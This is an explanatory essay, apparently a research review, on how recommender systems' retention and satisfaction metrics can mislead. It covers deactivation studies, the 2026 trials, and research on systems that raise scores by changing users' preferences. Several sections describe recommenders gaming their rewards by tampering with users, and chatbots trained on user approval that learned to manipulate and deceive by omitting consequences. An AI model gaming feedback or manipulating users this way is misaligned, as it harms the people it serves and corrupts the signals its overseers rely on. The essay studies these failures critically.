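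These effects are small. Averaged over both platforms and all three questions, they are equivalent to 3.8 percent of people saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the 61 outcomes in their plan. Leaving Instagram seemed to help women aged 18 to 24 most, by 0.111 standard deviations, and leaving Facebook seemed to help people over 35, but the researchers had not planned these comparisons.

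For retention, the direction of the effect matters more than its size. Before the experiment, about 90 percent of participants used the platform on any given day, which any company would consider excellent retention. Yet when they stopped using it, they felt slightly better on average, or at least no worse. Heavier users did not differ significantly from lighter users in how much they gained by leaving, so heavy use was not a sign that the platform was doing someone more good or more harm.

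Some users may still benefit from Facebook, since an average effect this close to zero is compatible with many people feeling worse without it and somewhat more feeling better. Mood is also only part of what people want from a platform. The people who quit in 2018 became less informed about the news, and someone who uses Facebook to keep up with family far away could reasonably accept being a little more anxious for that contact.

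The sample also biases the result. Fewer than 1 percent of the people Meta invited completed the study, and the study excluded anyone who would not give up the platform for $25 a week, which probably removed many of those who value it most. The people who left Instagram also spent all the time this freed up on other apps. Their results therefore compare Instagram with TikTok, YouTube and other apps, and provide little evidence about how it compares with an evening with friends.

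### Staying because everyone else is there

In both experiments, people left individually while their friends stayed. That may make leaving look worse than it would be if everyone left together.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues examined this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025) with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much each student would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else carried on. Then they asked the same question assuming that the other participants at the student's university had also been offered money to deactivate. Finally, they asked what the student would pay, or would need to be paid, for all the participants to deactivate together. The students had reason to answer honestly because the researchers could carry out a choice at a randomly drawn price.

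| Situation | TikTok users, average | Instagram users, average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student deactivates | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| The others have been offered money to deactivate | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| All participants deactivate together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

By this measure, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users would be better off if nobody around them had the app. Bursztyn and colleagues call the situation a product market trap. It arises when not using a product gets worse as more people use it. If $X$ is the share of other people who use the app, and $u(0,X)$ is how well off someone is without it, compared with a world where nobody has it, then

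value of using the app, given that others do = value of the app's existence − $u(0,X)$

For the average TikTok user, $55 = -24 - u(0,X)$, so $u(0,X)$ is −79. Being without TikTok while everyone else has it is as bad for this student as losing $79. Using it reduces the loss to $24, so the student uses it. For Instagram, the loss is $53 without the app and $6 with it.

Everyone in this example has self-control. They decide on reflection to open the app, correctly expecting to be better off than if they stayed away, but they would still prefer that the app did not exist. The trap is therefore a separate problem from the one Kleinberg and colleagues describe, and helping people control themselves wouldn't remove it.

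To check whether the students simply disliked technology companies or phones, the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, which have no comparable social side. The students valued the existence of map apps. The researchers' policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (2026), adds that only 5 percent would prefer a world without them. Among users who wished that TikTok or Instagram would go away for their whole circle, the most common main reason for staying was fear of missing out, given by 40 percent of those TikTok users and 76 percent of those Instagram users.

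It is less certain how large the trap is than that it exists. When the researchers asked directly, 33 percent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without it, well below the 60 percent implied by their answers about money. For Instagram, the direct question gave 57 percent and the answers about money implied 46 percent. The students also thought there was only about a 45 percent chance that the mass deactivation of Instagram would happen, and college students may care more than other adults about what their classmates are looking at. Even using the higher figure for each app, about four in ten users don't mind that it exists, and many of them presumably like it.

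A company can exploit this kind of trap to raise retention without improving its feed, by making absence more uncomfortable. For example, it can notify a user that three friends have commented on a photo. Bursztyn and colleagues point to the green bubbles that mark texts from people without an iPhone, which may increase iPhone sales by making it embarrassing not to have one. An A/B test can show that version B brings people back more often than version A, but it won't reveal the trap, because the two groups have the same friends on the same platform. Both groups may be worse off than if neither version existed.

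### Recommending what people wish they wanted

If behavior reflects both what users want in the moment and what they want on reflection, a company could try asking them about the latter. Khambatta and colleagues did this in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023). In an experiment with 6,488 people, they compared a recommender that learned people's actual preferences with one that learned their ideal preferences, meaning what they wished they preferred.

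People who got the ideal recommendations clicked somewhat less, but they were more likely to feel better off and to think their time had been well spent. They were also willing to pay more for the service and said they were more likely to use it again. The intention to return was therefore a better sign of welfare than clicks were here, as a defender of retention would predict.

However, these people reported only that they intended to return, and they were trying a new service, so they had no habit of opening it and no friends on it to miss. On Meta's established platforms, saying that a video was worth their time did not predict whether people came back the next day. Perhaps habit and friends bring them back whatever they thought of the last video. Someone trying a new service has only its quality to go on, so their return is better evidence that the service benefits them.

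Relying on ideals is also risky. Many people would like to be the sort of person who watches history documentaries, but they might never open an app that showed them nothing else, even if they admired it. The experiment suggests that giving ideals more influence than they have now would help, but not that ideals should determine everything people see.

### What the trials revealed

Two American trials in 2026 gave outsiders another view of what the companies were trying to increase. In August, Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified against the company in a federal court in Oakland, where states had accused it of designing its products to addict children. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Béjar's testimony that Meta had concentrated on how often and for how long people used its products, even when this harmed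 their mental health. He said Meta did this because it earns nothing from people who are not using its products.

By Béjar's account, Meta was pursuing both retention ("how often") and time spent ("how long"), for a commercial reason that doesn't require users to benefit. Béjar is a critic of Meta and was describing its priorities, not a formula. Adam Mosseri, now the head of Instagram, defended its record on child safety at the same trial. Goodrow's denial that YouTube was designed to maximize time came in the other trial, in Los Angeles.

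The plaintiff in the Los Angeles case, a woman aged 20, said that her addiction to social media began in childhood and made her mental health worse. In March the jury found that negligence by both Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the judge refused a new trial in June and that both companies appealed in July.

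Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which they said could lead to longer, less intentional use. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, they were accusing the companies of raising $p$. The companies questioned whether the case was really about other people's videos and posts, for which the federal law Section 230 shields them from liability. YouTube also argued that it isn't a social media platform.

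Perhaps their best defense is about causation. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor quoted in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* (Bansal, 2026), says it is hard for a plaintiff to show that a specific feature caused her harm. The deactivation experiments illustrate the difficulty, since they needed tens of thousands of people to detect an average effect of a twentieth of a standard deviation. But a small average effect doesn't rule out severe harm to one person. The verdict is about one plaintiff, so it doesn't show how most people who return to YouTube or Instagram are doing.

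Later trials might have revealed more about the companies' internal goals, including their targets for bringing users back, but the companies settled. The Oakland trial ended after little more than a week, when Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states. By early November, Bansal reports, companies had also settled the next test cases in Los Angeles, including one against Snap just as opening statements were due. Sarah Gardner of the Heat Initiative, a child safety group, believes that Snap wanted to keep thousands of internal documents from the public. The settlements aren't admissions of liability.

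### What the new rules restrict

Under the proposed settlement, Meta would put a hard cap on children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, add pauses, and stop sending push notifications during school hours. These terms would limit how much children use the apps and how often notifications prompt them to return, but they don't specify what Meta's ranking should maximize while children are using the apps.

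California's new law goes further. Rijo (2026), in *Google sues to block California's under-16 feed ban on YouTube*, reports that from January 1, 2027, Assembly Bill 1709 will bar platforms from giving users under 16 a personalized feed or autoplaying the next video for them, with fines of up to $50,000 for each child affected. Google says this applies even if a parent consents. It sued on November 4, arguing that choosing the next video is a publisher's work, which Section 230 protects, and that the ban on personalized feeds also violates the First Amendment. Its challenge to an earlier California law on young people's feeds failed at the preliminary stage in August.

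The California law restricts the information a feed can use, whatever its objective. A feed that relied on what a child had watched before would be illegal whether it optimized for the child's predicted survey answers or for bringing the child back every 20 minutes. This rule is crude, but regulators can check compliance without seeing the value function or deciding which objective is good for children.

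The European Union relies more on disclosure and choice. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to state the main criteria behind their recommendations. The largest platforms must also offer a version of each feed that isn't based on profiling the user, and must assess and reduce serious risks, including risks to mental well-being. Adults can keep the personalized feed. This setting suits people whose impulses conflict with their longer-term goals, because they can choose it before they start watching. It doesn't help much with a collective trap, where people stay on an app because their friends are there, since their friends will still be there after they change the setting.

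### When is a return good evidence?

A return is stronger evidence that the user is better off when they came back deliberately and had a good alternative. Someone who looks up a recipe on the same site every Sunday, with dozens of other sites to choose from, is probably getting good recipes. If a student opens Instagram forty times a day because all of her classmates do, her returns are much weaker evidence that she is better off.

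When a company compares two versions of a feed, what higher retention means also depends on how the versions differ. If one version has less clickbait and more people are coming back to it a year later, the likely reason is that it disappoints them less. If it has more autoplay or more notifications about friends' activity, people could be returning because of temptation or fear of missing out, and the company needs other evidence before calling the change an improvement.

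A lasting fall in retention is usually stronger evidence that a platform is serving its users badly than a rise is evidence that it is serving them well, because people who leave do so despite their habits and their friends. But lower use is not always a bad sign. The tool that let people set their own limits reduced their use by 22 minutes a day, apparently because they wanted to cut back, and a company that judged the tool by activity alone would have removed it.

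## Can a recommender raise satisfaction by changing its users?

A company can improve its satisfaction scores by serving its users better or by making them easier to please. If people rate a video app's recommendations more highly this year than last, the app may be finding better videos, or its users may have come to like whatever kind of video it has most of. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because the app's earlier recommendations have already influenced the people giving the scores.

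A recommender can learn to raise satisfaction by changing its users even if no engineer intends it. Training makes a system repeat whatever raised its score, whether or not the score rose for a good reason.

The experiment that demoted hostile political posts on X showed that feeds can influence people. The narrower worry about satisfaction scores is that training on them rewards a system for changing its users, and that the resulting rise in scores looks the same as one produced by better service.

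### Bob and the conspiracy videos

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how this can happen in a small model. Training normally assumes a single reward function, a fixed rule that gives the value of each action. Their model has a whole family of them:

$R_\theta(s,a,s')$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is what the system does and $s'$ is the situation that follows. The extra symbol, $\theta$, is the person's state of mind, including tastes, beliefs and mood. The system's actions can change $\theta$, and so change how the person judges what comes next. The researchers call this model a dynamic reward Markov decision process.

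Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a recommender can show him conspiracy content or do nothing. One exposure is enough to turn him into a conspiracy theorist, and he turns back as soon as the recommender does nothing. His ratings depend on his state of mind:

| | Show conspiracy content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he starts out | −100 | +10 |
| Bob the conspiracy theorist | +100 | −100 |

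Suppose the recommender's score is the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step. Bob rates the first conspiracy video −100, but he is a believer by the second, so he rates it and every later one +100. After $n$ steps the total is $100n-200$, compared with $10n$ if the recommender does nothing.

| Steps | Always show conspiracy content | Always do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
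| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing Bob produces a net gain from the third step onward. A stronger objection from him would only delay this. If he had rated the first video −1,000, the net gain would begin at the thirteenth step.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for models with two states of mind and a change the system can't undo. If the person's average rating after the change is higher than the best average available without it, the policy that scores highest over a long enough period always makes the change.

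A single survey at the end favors influence even more. Before watching the three conspiracy videos, Bob would have rated them −300 in total. Afterward, he gives each of them +100, for a total of 300, compared with the 30 he would have given if the recommender had left him alone. Because the data no longer include his original objection, influence now scores higher after just one step, by 100 to 10.

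This result is awkward for ex post objectives, whose main appeal is hindsight. Even an item-level survey comes after the video, so it would record any change of mind the video caused. In practice a single video rarely changes anyone as much as it changes Bob, but a survey about the past year covers a much longer period in which such changes can happen.

Bob's two selves disagree about what he should see. In another of the paper's examples, both selves prefer the same thing, but the system scores higher by showing the opposite. To illustrate the example's numbers, suppose a viewer with high standards rates good videos 5 and junk 0. Watching junk lowers the viewer's standards, so that good videos then get 25 and junk gets 20. Watching a good video restores them. The viewer always prefers good videos, but the recommender can score higher by lowering the viewer's standards. Three good videos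 in a row score 15, while junk, junk and then a good video score 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

These totals may mean very little, since they assume that a point from one version of a person is worth the same as a point from another. If Bob knew how the recommender added up his ratings, he could protect himself by rating the first video −10,000, and the conspiracy theorist could answer with +10,000. Carroll and colleagues agree that such comparisons are doubtful, and regard this as a reason not to trust the sum. A company that maximizes total satisfaction over time makes these comparisons even if nobody there has thought about them.

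### When the user is glad to have changed

In the paper's second story, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone +10. Once energized, she rates being nudged +100 and being left alone −100. Her ratings and the way her state of mind changes are identical to Bob's, but many people would say that the trainer should nudge her.

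People's tastes often change through learning, and they are often right to be pleased about it. Someone who learns to follow chess will enjoy games that once seemed uneventful. Their later ratings are better informed than their earlier ones, and a recommender that helped them learn has benefited them. Pinterest includes a mild version of this in its training by rewarding Pins that get people interested in an unfamiliar subject.

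Not every change in taste is damage. But since Bob and Diana produce the same data, no formula that uses only their ratings can score Diana's change as good and Bob's as bad. Telling the two apart requires other information, such as whether the person learned something true, or would still approve of the change if they knew how it came about.

Judging everything by what the person wanted at the start protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the company first records his preferences, the system will keep him one, and if he later loses interest by himself, it will score higher by reviving that interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A chess learner would have a milder version of the problem, because their feed would keep serving what they liked as a beginner.

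A person's starting preferences may also be a poor guide to what they will enjoy. The researchers adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a life he turns out to hate and keep him in it.

A stricter rule allows the system to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to having no system. This works for someone who can't decide between becoming a cook and a teacher, if the undecided person, the future cook and the future teacher all agree that staying undecided is worst. Under this rule, the system would do nothing for either Bob or Diana, which seems right for Bob but makes Diana's trainer useless. The paper compares eight such rules and finds that each either permits influence people would object to or forbids too much.

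### Which systems get rewarded for influence?

If a ranker predicts whether someone will click on the next video and is scored only on that click, changing the person does little to raise its score, because any benefit would come from later clicks. When training covers ten sessions, however, a recommendation that does badly today can still raise the total score by making the user easier to please next week. Kuaishou's RLUR is one system trained across sessions, though it can act only by adjusting eight ranking weights.

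Short horizons also cause problems. Clickbait changes users too, because they learn to distrust the feed, and a system trained only to get the next click isn't penalized for that. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. A longer horizon lets training account for this slow damage, but it also lets training reward the system for slowly influencing users. A company that extends the horizon to get rid of clickbait could end up rewarding habit formation instead.

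Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* that most practical recommenders estimate only a user's immediate response. Their system, SlateQ, which YouTube tested on its homepage, estimates how much engagement will follow from each recommendation over a longer period. They report significant gains over recommenders that look only at the next response. Jim McFadden, the YouTube engineer who had worried that people were wasting their evenings, was a co-author. The paper mentions probing a user's interests and improving satisfaction as reasons to give up some engagement now for more later. Those are good reasons, but SlateQ's reward was engagement rather than survey answers, and the same training would also reward a recommendation that raised later engagement by narrowing someone's tastes.

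It isn't always obvious how far ahead a system optimizes. Many rankers score one item at a time but predict an outcome known only later, such as total watch time for the session or whether the user will come back. Carroll and colleagues show that repeatedly retraining such a ranker can lead to the same result as reinforcement learning over the whole period.

Suppose a ranker shows many people like Bob whatever they currently like, apart from an occasional random choice. Most never see a conspiracy video, but a few get one by chance, become believers, and are then shown more because they now like them. In the company's records, the three-step total will be 100 for these few and 30 for everyone else. At the next retraining, a model that predicts three-step totals will score the conspiracy video higher for everyone like Bob, although it still ranks one item at a time and contains no plan to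 change anyone.

The proof assumes accurate predictions and stable conditions, and real platforms have neither. They also reshuffle the ranking for variety. Still, the proof implies that the signal a ranker predicts matters more than whether its engineers call the method reinforcement learning. Ranking by the predicted chance that a user will return next month favors influencing the user more than ranking by the predicted star rating for the next video does.

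How easily a recommender can raise predicted satisfaction by changing its users also depends on how the company updates its survey model. Kuaishou's EASQ learns from new answers as they arrive, so if the recommendations had changed users' standards, its predictions would come to reflect the new standards. A model trained on older answers would still partly reflect the old standards, so its predictions would be less up to date, but it would be harder for a recommender to raise them by changing users.

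A system can also change people without being rewarded for it. Suppose a ranker only predicts the next click. Someone who clicks on two cooking videos gets more of them, gets to know the cooks, and grows fonder of cooking videos. Limiting a system to optimizing one step at a time therefore removes a reason to influence users, but the system can still influence them. This unrewarded influence may push them in any direction, not just toward whatever raises the score.

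### Simulated users

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates both kinds of influence. The simulated users adapt their tastes to what they expect the feed to offer, while giving some weight to the tastes they already have. The researchers also made simulated users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a recommender could get more engagement by moving users toward those tastes.

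They then scored each recommender's choices in three ways: by users' tastes at the time, by their tastes at the start, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The last is a rough stand-in for how users' tastes would change without a recommender.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Tastes at the start | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
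| Trained one step at a time | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Trained for the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Trained for the long term, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31 percent more engagement than the one-step version, so it would have won an ordinary A/B test. But its score was slightly negative when its choices were judged by the tastes users started with. The one-step recommender's score also fell by about two-thirds on this measure. It had shifted users' tastes in the same direction, though less far, even though its training did not reward it for doing so.

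The penalty worked, but it reduced engagement by about 30 percent compared with the unpenalized long-term recommender, to a level below even that of the one-step version. The paper describes this as slightly lower engagement, but companies that count a 0.05 percent gain in retention as a success would consider the drop very large.

A real platform also can't look up its users' tastes, so the researchers tested whether a model could infer them from past choices. The model ranked the penalized and unpenalized long-term recommenders correctly but greatly overestimated the scores of the harmful, unpenalized one. It estimated a score of 1.28 by users' starting tastes, when the true score was −0.08, and 2.05 by the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations, when the true score was −1.09. An engineer who saw only the estimates might have concluded that users were getting somewhat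 less of what they wanted, and missed that the recommendations had become worthless or worse by those standards.

The main limitation, which Carroll and colleagues acknowledge, is that they chose conditions that would reward the recommender for influencing users. The simulation shows that ordinary training can find a way to do this when one exists, but it can't show how often one exists on a real platform.

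Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give a more exact test for rewarded influence. They compare the recommender's policy with one trained the same way in a world where recommendations don't affect what users later like. If the two policies would make different recommendations in some situation, the real policy is exploiting what they call user tampering. The fondness for cooking videos doesn't count as tampering by this test, because a ranker that considers only the next click would have made the same choices in both worlds.

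They also explain why a common safeguard, protecting the rule that calculates a system's reward, doesn't prevent user tampering. Researchers have studied systems that interfere with their own reward, for example by corrupting that rule. In user tampering, the rule stays intact and the system counts real clicks correctly, but it has changed the person clicking.

In their simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The simulation draws on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can polarize people, so each right-wing article shown to this user raises their chance of clicking on left-wing articles, up to a limit of 75 percent.

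The trained recommender learned a three-part strategy. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying the user's political side, then much of the second quarter showing articles from the other side, which the user mostly ignored. For the rest of the session it showed articles from the user's own side, which by then got many more clicks. It used this strategy on both left-wing and right-wing users, and on users it had not been trained on. It did not use the strategy on the centrist, because nothing it showed could change a centrist in this simulation.

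Rough arithmetic shows how this can increase clicks. Thirty left-wing articles, each with a 40 percent chance of being clicked, would get 12 clicks. If eight right-wing articles were enough to reach the 75 percent limit, those eight would get about one click and the remaining 22 articles about 16, for a total of about 17.

However, a much cruder rule earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the session, then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced the polarizing strategy when an alternative did about as well. The crude rule would also polarize the user somewhat, though by accident, because about three of its first ten articles would come from the opposing side.

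The result also depends heavily on the assumption that opposing views polarize people. In the field experiment by Stray and colleagues, adding credible news from across the political spectrum slightly reduced hostility between parties. Credible news differs from partisan articles from the other side, but the strategy would fail on any platform where opposing views made people less polarized. Kasirzadeh and Evans call their model greatly simplified and present it as a test of whether a recommender can learn to tamper with its users, not as a forecast.

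### What happens with real people?

The most direct experiments on people concern ratings. Carroll and colleagues cite studies by Cosley and others (2003) and Adomavicius and others (2013) among the evidence that recommenders influence preferences. In these studies, people saw a system's predicted rating before giving their own. Their ratings moved toward the prediction even when the researchers had altered it, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

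Anchoring can make a recommender look better than it is. Suppose a film site tells someone they will give a film 4.5 stars. They would otherwise have given it 3, but after seeing the prediction they give it 3.5. The site's error falls from 1.5 stars to 1, and its average rating rises, although its choice of film was no better. If the site then trains on that rating, it will recommend similar films.

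It is less clear that the person now likes the film more, since they may only have become unsure what number to write down. The survey questions that YouTube, Kuaishou and Meta have described don't display a predicted answer, so this kind of anchoring probably doesn't explain their results. The experiments do show that a recommender can raise its ratings without improving its recommendations, which is part of the worry about Bob.

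Researchers have also studied whether YouTube leads people from moderate videos toward extreme ones. Many of their audits use automated accounts, which can measure what the system offers but have no tastes to change. In one audit, by Liu, Wu and Resnick, YouTube's homepage offered accounts more of the political topic they had been watching. This shows that YouTube followed an apparent interest, but not that it created one, because the researchers had decided in advance what the accounts would watch.

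Studies of real viewing histories follow actual people, but they can't easily show what caused a change in viewing. Someone who moves from mainstream commentary to extremist channels over two years may have been responding to YouTube's suggestions, a friend's links or events in the news. YouTube began to demote borderline videos more widely in 2019, so earlier findings may not describe the current system.

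Even a clear finding of drift would be only part of the evidence needed to match the story about Bob. Researchers would have to show that the recommendations changed what people wanted, that this change made people rate their recommendations more highly, and that the higher ratings led the system to do more of the same. An audit that counts extreme videos doesn't test any of these steps.

The closest demonstration of the whole sequence comes from chatbots. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on simulated user feedback, such as a thumbs up, and found that the models learned extreme forms of "feedback gaming", including manipulation. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, quotes a model's reasoning as it plans to make quitting sound like a bad idea by stressing the benefits of carrying on and omitting the negative consequences. A recommender has less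 scope for this because it has to choose from things other people have made, while a chatbot can write whatever is most likely to win over the user. The users in the study were also simulated, but the models were trained only to get approval, and some got it in ways that real users would have had good reason to resent.

Nobody has shown that a deployed recommender raised its survey scores by changing what its users want. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured", and the 2024 paper still left open whether real recommenders find harmful long-term strategies. The published tests of survey-based ranking at Google, Kuaishou, Meta and TikTok report ratings, complaints, engagement and, in some cases, retention, but not whether users' tastes changed or whether users would have wanted that change beforehand.

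Better matching is the likelier explanation for the results of most of those tests. Kuaishou's test of EASQ lasted seven days, which is very little time to change anyone's tastes, and its ranker was trained to predict answers about single videos. Google's experiment with predicted ratings could somewhat more plausibly have changed users, because it ran for more than a month and its reward counted what users did later. But dismissals fell by much more than five-star answers rose, so it seems more likely that the system avoided unwelcome videos than that it changed users' tastes.

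Pinterest's bonus for new interests comes closest to deliberately rewarding a change in users. Pinterest introduced it with two other rewards, so we can't tell how much of the published gain in activity came from changed interests. People who took up pottery or gardening because of the bonus may well be glad they did, but the published results include no survey scores.

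## How could one tell better-served users from users who only report satisfaction?

A satisfaction score is an average of the answers a company receives. It can rise because the recommendations improved, but also because fewer unhappy people answered, unhappy people left, or the same people became easier to please. An A/B test doesn't rule out the other causes, since each version can affect who answers, who stays and what they expect. A company has to check for each one separately.

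### People who ignore the survey

*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) found that more satisfied users of a large Google recommender were more likely to answer satisfaction surveys. Overall, users answered about 2 percent of the surveys they saw. A model trained on those answers learns mostly from satisfied users and may misjudge everyone else.

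The usual remedy is to weight each answer by the inverse of the person's chance of giving one. If someone had a 1 in 25 chance of answering, their answer counts 25 times, standing in for 24 similar people who didn't respond. The corrected average is

$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_i s_i/p_i}{\sum_i 1/p_i}$

where $s_i$ is person $i$'s answer and $p_i$ the estimated chance that they would answer. Here is an invented example.

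| | Regular users | Occasional users |
|---|---|---|
| Number surveyed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actually satisfied | 800 | 400 |
| Chance of answering | 4% | 1% |
| Answers received | 40 | 10 |
| Answers that say "satisfied" | 32 | 4 |
| Weight of each answer | 25 | 100 |

Of the 50 respondents, 36 (72 percent) said they were satisfied. Weighting their answers gives the correct figure, which is (32 × 25 + 4 × 100) / 2,000, or 60 percent.

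Google's engineers used such weights to train their satisfaction model. They added a second output to the network that predicts whether a user will respond, and used its predictions to set the weights. With a very large weight, one unusual answer can count for thousands of people and make the results unstable, so the engineers capped the weights. Capping leaves some of the bias in place. With a cap of 50 in the example above, the estimate would be 67 percent.

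In a live test, the weighted model reduced unsatisfying engagement overall. The reduction was largest among people who had rarely answered surveys, while unsatisfying engagement rose slightly among those who answered most often. One would expect this if the old model had favored frequent responders over other people.

Weighting works only if people with the same estimated chance of answering are equally satisfied whether or not they answer. Suppose that satisfied occasional users answer 1.75 percent of the time and dissatisfied ones only 0.5 percent. The company still gets ten answers from this group, but seven are favorable, and the weighted estimate becomes 75 percent instead of 60. The company's data would not reveal the error. Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta estimated the chance of answering from age, region, time on the platform and activity, so their weights can't correct the estimate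 if, among people who match on all of these, the happier ones answer more often.

To find out how many of its users are satisfied, a company has to get answers from people who normally ignore surveys, for example by paying a random sample of users to respond. If 2 percent answer and 72 percent of them are satisfied, the true figure could be anywhere from 1.4 to 99.4 percent, depending on what the others think. If 80 percent answer when paid and 60 percent of them are satisfied, the range narrows to 48 to 68 percent.

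A new version of a recommender can change who answers a satisfaction survey, which can bias an A/B test even though random assignment puts the same kinds of people in both groups. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, simulated 5,000 tests in which both versions satisfied users equally, but 15 percent of users answered the survey under one version and 9 percent under the other. Comparing the answers directly gave the first version a false lead of 7 percentage points.

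Weighting reduced the average error only to 5.7 points, although the researchers supplied the exact traits that determined both satisfaction and whether people responded. Another method, which predicts how nonresponders would have answered, removed nearly all of the average error, but a typical single test was still off by about 6 points. The size of these errors depends on how the researchers built the simulation, but an error of 7 points is far larger than the changes in survey answers that companies report as successes. Companies should therefore at least publish the response rate in each group.

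Correcting for who responds can substantially change a survey's results. Yu and colleagues weighted TikTok users' survey answers using the predicted chance of responding, both in training and in measuring the outcome. The change to the training reduced complaints about sexual content by 1.44 percent in the raw answers and by 3.9 percent in the weighted answers. The larger figure may be closer to the truth, but the weights for training and evaluation came from the same predictions, so a mistake in them could affect both.

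### Videos that people skipped

Companies also introduce bias by choosing which videos to ask about. Kuaishou shows its question only after some viewing, so people who swipe away at once are missing from the results. Google's engineers likewise surveyed users about items those users had recently engaged with.

Suppose a company shows a video to 100 people and surveys those who don't skip it. Fifty people stay and 40 of them are satisfied, so the survey score is 80 percent. After a change to the ranking, only 30 of every 100 people stay, and 27 of them are satisfied. The survey score rises to 90 percent, but the number of people who got a video they liked falls from 40 to 27 in every 100.

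One safeguard is to report satisfied viewers per 100 videos shown, alongside the share of videos skipped. Another is to ask users about randomly chosen videos, including ones they skipped, as Bakhshi and colleagues did. People who left a video after one second can still say whether they wanted it in their feed, even if they can't say much about its quality.

This affects more than the survey score, because engineers also use the answers to judge other methods. Shao and colleagues at Kuaishou used the company's questionnaire answers as an approximation of the truth when they checked whether a new ranking method matched what users wanted. That check can show whether the method orders watched videos well, but not whether it avoids videos that people reject immediately.

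### Users who have left

An app's average rating can rise when unhappy users stop using it. If 60 users rate an app 4.5 and 40 rate it 2.5, the average is 3.7. If 20 of the unhappy users leave, the average rises to 4.0, even though the app hasn't improved for anyone.

Measuring retention catches this, since only 80 of the 100 users remain. But the total number of users can hide it too. If 20 new people who rate the app 4.5 replace those who left, the company again has 100 users, and the average rises to 4.1. The company therefore has to track the original users. In an A/B test, that means comparing everyone originally assigned to each version, including those who quit.

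Retention can in turn bias an A/B test, because users take time to leave. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, models a service that gains the same number of new users in every period. At the end of each one, a user leaves for good with probability

$(1-q)(1-e)$

where $q$ is the quality of the recommendations they get and $e$ is everything else that keeps them there, such as personality or free time. The company can't observe $e$.

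In one of Ma's examples, half of the new users get recommendations with a quality of 0.75 and half get 0.25. A new algorithm lowers the 0.75 to about 0.70 and raises the 0.25 to about 0.44. The figures below assume that 1,000 people join each month.

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm, first month | New algorithm, long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quality | 0.625 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Share of users leaving each month | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |
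| Users at the end of the month | 7,111 | 7,142 | 6,862 |

A one-month test would favor the new algorithm on every measure, but in the long run it is worse on all of them. The badly served users gain a lot quickly. The well-served users lose only a little, but they normally stay for a long time, so their extra departures add up over many months. The number of users doesn't fall below its old level until the seventh month.

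Ma's model is deliberately simple, so it shows that this can happen, not how often it does. Ma nevertheless doubts that Kuaishou's months-long test of RLUR ran long enough for the results to settle. Stray and colleagues think their six-month experiment probably captured the lasting effect, because people in the industry find that users adjust to a new ranking in about three months. Both could be right, since one person can adjust to a feed much faster than a platform's user population turns over.

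In Ma's example, breaking down the first month's results would have shown that recommendations had become worse for the well-served users, who made up three-quarters of the people on the service. A company can also track people who join during the test to see how each version affects newcomers as well as those who had already decided to stay.

### How many people a test needs

Even when every user answers honestly and nobody leaves, a test can miss an effect because it is too small. The effects on well-being that Cunningham and colleagues describe, typically below 0.05 standard deviations, are especially hard to detect. The number of users needed in each group is roughly

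$n\approx\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2}\approx\frac{16}{d^2}$

where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect.

| Size of effect | Answers needed per group | People to survey per group if 2% answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| 0.05 | 6,400 | 320,000 |
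| 0.02 | 40,000 | 2,000,000 |

A study with 1,000 people per group could reliably detect only effects above about 0.13 standard deviations. If it finds no effect, the ranking may still have one several times the usual size. Few experiments on well-being have been as large as Facebook's survey of 100,000 people about meaningful social interactions (MSI).

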